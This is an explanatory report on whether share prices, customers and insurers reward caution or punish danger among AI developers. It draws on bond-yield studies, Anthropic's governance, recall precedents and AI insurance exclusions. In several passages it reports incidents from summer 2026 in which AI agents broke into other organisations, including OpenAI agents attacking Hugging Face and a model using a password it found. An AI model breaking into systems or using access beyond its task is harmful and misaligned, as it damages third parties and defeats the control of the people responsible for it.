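V(Y) ÷ V(Y′) = E[M·Y | M > 0] ÷ E[M·Y′ | M > 0]

M is the stochastic discount factor, a measure of how much investors value an extra dollar in each possible future. M is zero after human extinction because nobody is left to spend the dollar. The formula includes only futures in which M is above zero, so the chance of extinction drops out of the ratio.

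Andrews and Farboodi use this to compare two kinds of government bond, but it also applies to developers' shares. Suppose two developers will each be worth $100 billion in ten years if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, each is worth $90 billion today if the chance of extinction is 10%, and $70 billion if it is 30%. In both cases the two developers are worth the same as each other, even if everyone knows that only one of them is creating the danger.

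Selling a dangerous developer's shares to buy a careful one's does not protect an investor from being killed by the dangerous developer's AI. That risk therefore gives investors who care only about money no reason to prefer the careful developer's shares. Investors could still refuse to hold the dangerous company's shares for moral reasons, and a developer that came close to disaster would probably face lawsuits and bans first. Investors would survive to bear those smaller losses, so the losses can lead the market to value careful and careless developers differently.

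Anthropic's price fell soon after the offering for more ordinary reasons. Tangermann attributes the fall to a sell-off that followed a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. 정 lists doubts about the profitability of AI investment, uncertainty over Nvidia's management and a possible rise in interest rates. So investors do reprice AI developers quickly when their expectations about profits change.

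### OpenAI's asking price

OpenAI has no share price, so the closest substitute is the valuation at which it raises money. A day after news broke that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). That was 64% more than its March valuation of $852 billion.

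The timing suggests that OpenAI did not expect investors to punish it severely for withholding a model. But $1.4 trillion was what the company hoped to get, and it had probably begun discussing the figure before the news about the model came out. OpenAI's business had also grown since March. Judging how investors viewed the decision would require knowing whether any of them changed an offer because of it.

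### What interest rates say about AI

If investors expected AI to transform the economy or end it, the effects should appear well beyond the shares of AI companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2026), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, look for them in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise the argument, people who expect to be much richer in future, or who doubt that they will be alive, have less reason to save today. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

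A simplified version of the relationship is

r ≈ ρ + p + γ·g − c

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, p is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings worthless, and g is expected growth in consumption. The parameter γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The last term, c, reflects the extra saving people do when the future is uncertain.

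If γ is 2, a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth raises the interest rate by two points, and an extra 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by one. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared countries and found higher medium-term real interest rates where people expected faster growth and where growth turned out faster.

Interest rates are a useful test of whether investors take transformative AI seriously, but a rise in rates is weak evidence that they fear it, because they could be expecting a boom rather than a catastrophe.

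### Bond yields around 30 model releases

In a paper revised in July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi examined how US government bond prices changed around the release of major AI models. They used 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They chose bonds because a safe bond's payments are fixed, so its price mostly reflects how investors value future money. A share price also depends on the company's expected profits.

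Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall generally began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which may reflect leaks or early access for outside testers.

Many other things moved bonds in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the fall could be chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. For windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after correcting for having tested many bonds, meaning that falls this extreme would occur less than 4% of the time if releases had no effect. With windows of 30 days it was 0.132, which is not significant by the usual standard.

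They then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, with a corrected p-value of 0.007 for the shorter window. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

The result was fairly robust. Dropping any one date made little difference, including 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Silicon Valley Bank had failed four days earlier, which could easily have distorted the bond market. Dropping some combinations of two or three dates removed the statistical significance, though yields still moved in the same direction.

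The fall is surprising, since both a boom and a catastrophe should push yields up. In the simplest model, investors came to expect slower growth, a lower chance of an extreme event, or both. To explain the average fall per release, expected growth would have to drop by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points respectively, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large.

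Even the second reading would not show that investors had become less afraid of AI, because the model's "extreme event" includes both extinction and a future so rich that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi could rule out only that changes in the event's probability explained the whole movement. If those changes had explained all of it, the price ratio described above would have stayed still around the releases, but it moved.

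Other explanations don't require investors to be pessimistic about growth. AI may enrich people who own shares while leaving the typical buyer of safe bonds worse off. Wealthy people may save much of what they gain from AI and put some of it into bonds. Or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the cost of insuring against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these mechanisms with their data.

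The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that investors treat AI progress as important for the whole economy. It doesn't show that they price its dangers, and it provides no evidence on whether they distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Share prices were even less informative, since neither the S&P 500 index of large American companies nor Nvidia's shares moved much differently around the releases than around random dates.

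A related paper by Daniel Björkegren, which Andrews and Farboodi cite, comes closest to distinguishing between developers using bond evidence. He found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and their developers can't recall. The rise could equally be a response to the danger of open models or to expected growth, because free models may spread the benefits of AI more widely.

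A pause suggests slower AI progress, as did the 13 releases after which forecasters pushed back their estimates of when general AI would arrive. If yields hardly moved around those releases, a six-week delay at one company is unlikely to move them noticeably.

### Whether a lower share price would change decisions

Even if investors one day marked down Anthropic's shares for carelessness, they would have little formal power to make its managers respond.

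Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Through Founder LLC, the seven co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A majority of the seven decides how to use that share, so any four founders can control it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that buyers of the ordinary shares can't change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

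The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express. That brings their combined share of the votes to about 61%.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's board. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trustees are supposed to be independent and have expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. Thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. Outside shareholders do not have the final say in either case.

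A falling share price could still affect Anthropic in other ways. Amodei held about 237 million shares after the offering, so losing the gain of 30 November would cost him roughly $3.5 billion on paper. Staff would notice too, since about 96% of them held more than $1 million in shares at the offering price, according to estimates in TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026). If the price fell far enough, some of them might leave for a rival.

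Anthropic may also need to sell more shares eventually. It has plenty of cash for now, but thezvi puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twice the minimum given in another report. If revenue grew more slowly than expected, a low share price would make it much more expensive to raise the remaining money.

These pressures encourage managers to do whatever raises the share price. That includes caution only if investors reward it, and so far there is no good evidence that they do. An Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares might urge Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to pause after a dangerous incident, or to release the next model sooner because OpenAI's models have overtaken Claude.

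### Protection for safety or a barrier to discipline

This uncertainty about what investors want is the main argument for letting the founders keep control. Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?* that Anthropic had insulated itself from investor pressure so that it could pursue what it says is best for humanity. Investors in a share priced at about 40 times the past year's revenue are betting on very fast growth, so many would probably dislike a long delay, but they couldn't vote in directors who would cancel it. Hughes and colleagues found that investors also rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest American banks.

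The counterargument is that the same structure would protect careless founders. If four of the seven decided to rush out a model after an internal warning, shareholders who expected a ruinous accident could sell, but they couldn't replace anyone. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warned that the founders and the trust may have different interests from other shareholders, and that their voting rights don't depend on how much of the company they own.

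The trust is the natural answer to this worry, because it can remove most of the board without owning much of the company. How reassuring that is depends on the trustees. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and doubts that it is an AI safety body. It would be tested if the founders wanted to do something the trustees thought too dangerous.

For now the case for insulating Anthropic from shareholders seems somewhat stronger, because outside investors have shown much more interest in its growth than in its safeguards. That could change after a serious accident, when shareholders might want more caution than the founders do, but the distribution of votes would stay the same. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would also slow any attempt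 by shareholders to replace the board.

The founders' control also makes a pause weaker evidence that they are careful, because managers whom shareholders can't remove risk less by announcing one, whether they are careful or not. An investor who wants to know if Anthropic will pause again has to judge seven founders and a handful of trustees, and can learn little about them from the share price.

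## Whether customers punish danger and reward caution

Customers can put pressure on a developer by not buying from it, even if its shareholders can't outvote the founders. Economists have looked for this pressure after product recalls, plane crashes and pollution. They have mostly measured it through share prices, reasoning that a company's shares will fall by more than its immediate costs would justify if investors expect customers to leave.

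### Recalls of drugs and cars

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, compared what shareholders lost after recalls of prescription drugs and cars with the direct costs, such as destroying or repairing the faulty products. The calculation is simple:

unexplained loss = fall in market value − direct costs of the recall

Market value fell by about twelve times the direct costs of a recall. On that estimate, a company that spent $10 million on a recall would lose about $120 million of market value, $110 million more than it spent. Jarrell and Peltzman interpreted the excess as lost goodwill.

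The unexplained part of the losses may include more than customers' distrust, because investors might also expect stricter regulation or more expensive quality control. Jarrell and Peltzman left later researchers to find out what form the losses took. *Market overreaction to product recall revisited*, which examined the recall of Firestone tyres linked to rollover accidents in Ford Explorers, also has difficulty separating customers' distrust from other causes. Ford and Bridgestone, which made the tyres, both initially lost far more market value than the recall directly cost, but investors had good reason to expect lawsuits from the accidents as well as lost sales.

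Jarrell and Peltzman also found that competitors' shares fell after a recall. A recall can hurt every company that makes a similar product, since it may frighten customers away from all of them or lead to new rules. If AI accidents have the same effect, a careful developer will lose business when a careless one has an accident, so being careful will give it less of an advantage.

Later studies cast doubt on the result for cars. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected the data on the car recalls and found little evidence of significant shareholder losses. Stephan's *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* studied 201 American recalls between 1980 and 2016 and found no significant average effect on share prices, either within two days before and after the announcement or within five.

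Car recalls may be too common for anyone to learn much from them. Drivers take the car to a dealer, get a free repair and carry on. Customers could likewise come to see break-ins by misbehaving AI agents as a normal part of using the technology if such break-ins became routine.

Even a large loss may not deter managers if they think it is unlikely. Suppose a manufacturer can save $50 million by using a weaker part, but believes the part has a 10% chance of causing a recall that would cost shareholders $300 million. The expected loss is $30 million, so the weaker part looks profitable.

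### Whose fault the accident was

In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) divided airline crashes by whether the airline was at fault, for instance through pilot error. Shares fell significantly only after crashes that were the airline's fault. They attributed the loss partly to higher insurance premiums and partly to damage to the airline's brand.

Investors seem to have considered what a crash revealed about how the airline was run. Both kinds of crash bring terrible publicity, so if investors had only been reacting to the headlines, they would have sold the shares in either case.

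Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that such losses make flying safer, because they think the losses give airlines no direct motive to improve safety. They also found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but attributed them to traders using the shares as short-term investments. Both studies could be partly right. Investors may correctly identify the airline at fault, and its managers may still care little about a fall in the share price they expect to be brief.

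Fault will often be harder to establish for AI than for aircraft. Official investigators usually determine why a plane crashed. After the break-ins of summer 2026, customers had to rely heavily on what the developers chose to disclose. In Anthropic's case, a customer could reasonably blame either the people who left the models connected to the internet or the model that used a password it found there. Those explanations have very different implications for whether the model is safe to buy.

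### Acting before anyone is hurt

The closest precedent for a voluntary pause comes from a study of consumer product recalls. *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (Chen, Ganesan and Liu, 2009) covers 153 American recalls between 1996 and 2007. It separates proactive recalls, in which (roughly) the company acted before anyone reported being harmed, from passive ones, in which it waited.

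Shares fell more after proactive recalls than after passive ones, across different kinds of companies and products. Chen, Ganesan and Liu suggest that investors took early action as a sign that the company expected large losses. The bad news about the product seems to have outweighed the good news about the company's caution.

This finding counts against the hope that markets will reward a pause, but it does not show that companies gain by hiding a danger. Every company in the study eventually recalled its product, so the comparison leaves out those that kept quiet and either got away with it or suffered a scandal. The study also measures only how investors reacted in the first few days. Customers might come to trust a proactive company more over the following years, but those early share prices would reflect that only if investors foresaw it.

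People who believe that companies profit from caution usually cite Johnson & Johnson's 1982 recall of the painkiller Tylenol. Seven people in the Chicago area died that autumn after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. The company withdrew about 31 million bottles, at a cost of more than $100 million, and brought the product back in tamper-resistant packaging. Tylenol lost most of its market share but recovered much of it within about a year. Stacker's *25 product recalls that rocked their company's stock price* presents this as one of the rare recalls that improved a company's image in the long run and attracted investors.

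But Tylenol is a weak precedent for a voluntary pause. Johnson & Johnson acted after people had died, so its withdrawal was more like OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack than like Anthropic's training delay. Somebody outside the company had added the poison, so customers had little reason to think the manufacturer was careless. Mitchell and Maloney's results suggest the market penalizes companies less in such cases.

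Customers could see the new seal on Tylenol bottles, but they can't see whether an AI developer has made its model weights harder to steal. Tylenol's recovery is also a poor guide to how recalls usually turn out, because people rarely talk about companies that withdrew a product responsibly and never recovered.

### When the victims are strangers

The people at risk in these cases were mostly customers, such as patients, drivers and passengers. An AI model could do most of its harm to people who have never dealt with its developer. Pollution is a better guide to how markets respond to that kind of harm.

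*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) examined 283 cases in which listed American companies were accused of breaking environmental laws between 1980 and 1991. After adjusting for market movements, share prices fell by an average of 1.58% when the first press report contained an allegation, and by 1.92% when it reported that the company had been charged or sued.

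The average fine or damage award was $9.43 million, and the average cost of forced compliance or cleaning up was $59.97 million. For scale, a company worth $4.4 billion would lose about $70 million if its shares fell by 1.58%, which is close to the sum of those two averages. (A few very large cases raise the averages. The median fine or award was only $600,000, and the median compliance or clean-up cost was $8 million.)

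Lott and colleagues concluded that shareholders' losses roughly equalled the company's legal costs, and that any further reputational loss was negligible. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, reached the same conclusion with a larger sample and also found that market value fell further at companies that faced larger legal penalties. The sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, 148 of them with documented fines, according to a summary by the investment manager Mirova.

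*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) replicated the original results and then repeated the study with more recent cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the average reputational loss was again insignificant.

Companies that cheat the people they do business with fare much worse. Lott and colleagues cite earlier research on private frauds, in which lost reputation made up more than 90% of the offending companies' losses. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that when companies had published false accounts, lost reputation made up 66.6% of the fall in their value and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. Investors were the main victims, but customers and suppliers could also decide the company was untrustworthy and change their terms.

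Lott and colleagues illustrate the difference with an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but they can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, because they don't buy electroplating. The company's customers have no direct reason to leave, because the plating is as good as before. The fishermen can sue or persuade the government to act, so most of the company's punishment comes from the law.

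There may be exceptions. Some customers may pay more to deal with a company that doesn't pollute, and others may suspect that a company that falsifies its pollution records would also lie about the quality of its products. On average, these effects were too weak for these studies to detect.

### What AI customers have a reason to punish

Whether customers discipline an AI developer should therefore depend heavily on who would suffer from a failure. The table gives a rough prediction for a business that buys access to a model and cares mainly about its own profits.

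| Failure | Who suffers first | Likely response of business customers |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files | The customer | Switch supplier or demand compensation |
| An agent breaks into an unrelated company | A stranger | Worry if the same thing could happen to them |
| A criminal uses the model to write malware | Strangers, perhaps including customers | Little, if the model still works well for them |
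| Developers lose control of a very powerful model | Everyone | Little beforehand, because one customer's decision barely changes the risk |

The second row shows why the comparison between AI and pollution is imperfect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed another company, but they also showed OpenAI's customers what similar agents might do with access to a network. A bank using such agents has more reason to worry about that than an electroplating company's customer has to worry about the company's pollution.

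In the last row, customers would suffer along with everyone else but still have little reason to act. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a bank $10 billion, and switching to a more careful developer would reduce the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million. Switching would be worth $10,000 to the bank. If the careful developer's model were worse and cost the bank $1 million a year in lost productivity, the bank would not switch. Thousands of customers switching together might reduce the risk substantially, but each has a reason to let the others do it.

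Customers are most likely to reward the kinds of safety that also make a product more dependable. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger misusing the model, even if that misuse could do far more harm.

### Sales through the summer's break-ins

Businesses seldom disclose why they chose or dropped an AI supplier, so sales are one of the few clues. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45%, to $16.8 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, even though it and OpenAI disclosed their break-ins that quarter.

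Anthropic earned $35 billion over the twelve months to the end of September, according to thezvi. Almost half of that came in the third quarter. Growth that fast depends on customers signing up for the first time or buying much more than before, and many of them must have done so after learning about the incidents.

Thezvi nevertheless thought that 45% was disappointing by Anthropic's standards. He blamed customers' dislike of several recent Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and problems with Anthropic's data retention terms for its Fable model. He also mentioned claims that people use AI less in the third quarter, but he did not list the break-ins as a reason.

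He also judged that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the summer's most prominent attack. If customers had been punishing danger, we would expect OpenAI to have lost ground. This is one commentator's reading of the market, and evidence from the buyers themselves would be better. Some buyers may have been tied to existing contracts, and large companies can take months to replace a supplier. Sales might also have grown faster without the incidents, but any punishment from customers was too small to stop rapid growth.

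As the complaint about data retention suggests, some precautions can also drive away responsible customers. A developer that wants to catch people misusing its model may need to keep records of what users asked it to do. A law firm or hospital may see those records as a threat to its clients' or patients' confidentiality.

The companies that worked with Anthropic on Mythos also got access to hacking abilities that few others had, so their participation doesn't show that they valued caution for its own sake. Safety work could also attract customers by making Claude more reliable, in which case they would be paying for a better product. Amodei's claim that customers sometimes reward responsible practices may still be true.

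Anthropic's description of its business suggests that capability matters more to customers than caution. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that expected customers to stay because of its caution would have less to fear from falling behind. A large share of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, which also suggests that its customers want the newest ones.

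A better test would compare renewals at OpenAI and its competitors before and after the Hugging Face attack, ideally among similar customers whose contracts end at about the same time. Researchers could also ask corporate buyers to choose between hypothetical models that differ in price, ability and safety record. Their choices would show how much more they would pay for a safer developer, although people may claim to care more about safety in a survey than they do when spending their company's money.

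### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Tomei and colleagues hoped that large buyers such as the American military would make developers safer by setting conditions for suppliers. In 2026, however, the military tried to make Anthropic drop some of its restrictions on how the military could use its models.

Anthropic had refused to give blanket permission for lawful uses of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, Nolan reports. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

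Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely agreed with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute could also affect Anthropic's other customers. In its prospectus, the company warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company that sells to the government might well avoid a supplier the government has labelled a risk, even if it agrees with Anthropic about surveillance.

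Only part of this counts as market discipline. A customer who wants a product without restrictions is free to buy elsewhere. But the president's order also covered agencies that might have been happy with Claude, and no private customer could have designated Anthropic a national security risk. So the case is poor evidence of how ordinary businesses feel about a developer's restrictions.

The designation is good evidence that an important customer can press a developer to be less cautious. So far the pressure does not seem to have influenced Anthropic much, as the company was still fighting the designation when its prospectus came out in October. It could do so because its revenue from other customers had grown enormously since February. A developer that depended more on government contracts might have given in, and Anthropic's rivals have seen what it put at risk by refusing.

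## How insurers price, exclude and encourage AI risk

Most customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A liability insurer has more reason to, because it pays when a stranger sues its client and wins. But it pays only up to the policy's limit, and only for harm that leads to a judgment or a settlement.

### How an insurer could make a developer more careful

Before selling a policy, an insurer can ask how a developer tests its models, then charge more if the answers are poor or refuse to sell. While the policy runs, it can send inspectors and require the developer to follow agreed practices. After an accident, it can refuse to pay if the developer broke those terms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that insurers sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation of their own clients.

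Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a client and on what terms, have begun asking AI companies for evaluation results, records of bias tests and rules for human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich. An insurer may later treat the company's answers as warranties and deny a claim if they were wrong. That would bind a developer more firmly than a voluntary safety policy, which the developer can rewrite.

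Insurance can also create moral hazard, where a developer takes more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $100 million, and could halve that chance by spending $3 million a year on a precaution. Without insurance, the precaution saves it an average of $5 million a year in losses, so it is worth buying.

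| Insurance | What the precaution saves the developer | Saving minus the $3m cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | +$2m |
| Full cover at a flat premium | Nothing | −$3m |
| $40m deductible, flat premium | $2m | −$1m |
| Full cover, premium that matches the risk | $5m | +$2m |
| $40m deductible, premium that half matches the risk | $3.5m | +$0.5m |

With full cover at a flat premium, the insurer gets all the benefit of the precaution, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. A deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays itself, gives the developer some of that benefit. In this case a $40 million deductible isn't enough, because the developer's benefit would be only 5% of that, or $2 million.

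A premium that matches the risk restores the developer's whole reward for taking a precaution, but only if the insurer knows the developer took it. In the last row the insurer isn't sure, so it passes on only half of the $3 million it expects to save on its share of the losses. Together with the deductible, that is just enough to make the precaution worthwhile. Insurers of AI will usually be in this position at best, since they can't inspect a model's alignment the way they can inspect a sprinkler system.

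### Exclusions for generative AI

Insurers took on most of their AI risk without deciding to. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, October 2026).

In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under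 the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

By April, several of the largest insurers, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG and W.R. Berkley, had already filed to use these forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, according to aicentral in *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed wording would have barred claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

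It is less clear how many businesses have lost cover. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 exclusion records "in force", with no state-approved product to replace the cover. But Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed the same 2,369 exclusions in 49 states, and refers to a "limited rollout" so far. At about 48 per state, the figure looks more like a count of insurers' filings than of customers' policies.

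The second reading is probably right, because a filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't add it to anyone's policy. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and a spokesman later said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. In July, Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, didn't know how many insurers were using them. According to the law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), many traditional policies still covered AI losses in April.

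### Why insurers are wary

Insurers can usually cope with a large loss at one client, but they worry more about a fault in a widely used model that causes losses at thousands of clients at once. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but called the wider failure a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

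An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the clients use the same AI model and it fails for all of them together, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The insurer has to hold far more capital in the second case, and it can't learn the true probability from a few years without losses.

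### What developers can buy

Specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, but only in small amounts. Munich Re offers up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which a former Anthropic employee co-founded, and the British insurer Testudo both have links to the Lloyd's of London market. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

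Policy terms can narrow this cover further. Some policies insure only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the client can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law. A developer that replaces its models every few months might have no cover under the first kind of policy for a model released during the policy year. The "black-box" exclusion could apply to nearly every large language model.

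OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The cover was a fraction of what OpenAI's lawsuits might cost, so the company was considering setting aside money from investors. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of the same report, adds that OpenAI had discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for earlier internet risks.

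A captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, may help with budgeting and claims but does little for market discipline. If OpenAI owned its insurer, no outsider would lose money when OpenAI misjudged a risk, or have that reason to check its safeguards.

Anthropic warned in its 2026 prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News reported. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes another warning, that cover for some AI liabilities might be unavailable on reasonable terms or "at all". Anthropic had already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not pay the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

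Sellers also reports rising costs for Anthropic's directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's leaders. This is the closest insurers have come to visibly repricing a developer. However, the increase may have had little to do with how dangerous the models are, because D&O insurance mostly covers shareholder lawsuits and regulatory investigations, and any company preparing an enormous stock-market offering would expect to pay more for it.

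### After the summer's break-ins

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face gave insurers a case to study. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reported that insurers were beginning to distinguish AI under meaningful human supervision from systems that act almost on their own. It advised insurers to ask clients who is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops an agent from reaching data outside its task. Clients with poor answers might face higher premiums or restricted cover. Verisk was considering an optional exclusion for agents by October.

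Existing policies might not have paid for OpenAI's liability in any case. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a developer's own cyber policy doesn't automatically cover an attack by its agent on someone else. Errors and omissions insurance generally requires a wrongful act by the developer, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. The victim was more likely to be covered, because insurers had not yet widely added AI exclusions to cyber policies.

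Insurers also began preparing for claims against executives. World Journal's *AI失控執行長要負責 保險賠償風險增*, a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report, says shareholders could sue OpenAI's directors for poor risk control if they could show the company lost money. The insurer might then have to pay under a directors and officers (D&O) policy.

In October Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, the largest in the world, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh would advise clients to leave insurers that imposed such exclusions. Marsh makes money from arranging insurance, so it has an interest in broad cover. The threat could still matter, because an insurer that loses clients to a more lenient competitor has to relax its standards or accept lower sales.

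### Whether a pause has changed anyone's terms

No insurer is known to have changed a developer's premium, limit or conditions because the developer paused or withheld a model. Insurance contracts are private, so this is only modest evidence that none has. Insurers tend to revise terms at renewal, usually once a year, so any response to Anthropic's November delay may not come until 2027.

Even a generous cut in premiums would be too small to influence the decision to pause. If Anthropic had $300 million of cover, as OpenAI reportedly had, and a six-week delay cut the yearly chance of a full payout from 2% to 1%, a fair yearly premium would fall by $3 million. On the rough estimate given earlier, the delay could put off about $2.6 billion of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter. For a one-point fall in risk to cut the premium by $2.6 billion, the insurer would have to cover losses of $260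 billion.

Insurance could discourage a pause. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances deny D&O cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That would give executives a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason not to want them in writing, and a public pause is a conspicuous record that managers knew about a danger. An insurer that wanted to encourage pauses would have to promise not to use them against its client.

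### Whether an exclusion is discipline

An exclusion counters moral hazard by making the developer itself pay for the accident. As in the first row of the table, the developer then has reason to take the precaution, at least if it could afford the damages.

A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless clients alike. The insurer has declined to judge the risk, so others learn nothing about it from the insurer's price, and a developer can't regain cover by improving its safeguards. This seems better described as withdrawal from pricing. An exclusion disciplines developers when the insurer will remove it for clients who meet a standard, or sell the cover back at a price that depends on their conduct.

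Insurers' withdrawal could be a step towards market discipline. Lam argued that underwriters who can't exclude a risk "might just walk away" from the client. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, thought some insurers would see an opportunity and charge extra for AI risk instead of excluding it. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes intermediate options such as sublimits, which cap what the insurer pays for AI losses within a larger policy.

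The exclusions may also shift costs to developers through their customers. A hospital whose general liability policy no longer covers AI has more reason to demand that the developer compensate it for any losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic discloses uncapped indemnities of this kind in its prospectus. But developers were offering unlimited indemnities before the standard exclusions took effect, so the exclusions can't be the original cause.

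### Insurance as private regulation

Legal scholars have long debated whether insurers make their clients safer. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) compares insurers to regulators, because both assess harm, decide which safety measures are worthwhile and monitor behaviour. Supporters of this view cite insurers that enforce safety codes, audit their clients and promote safer technology.

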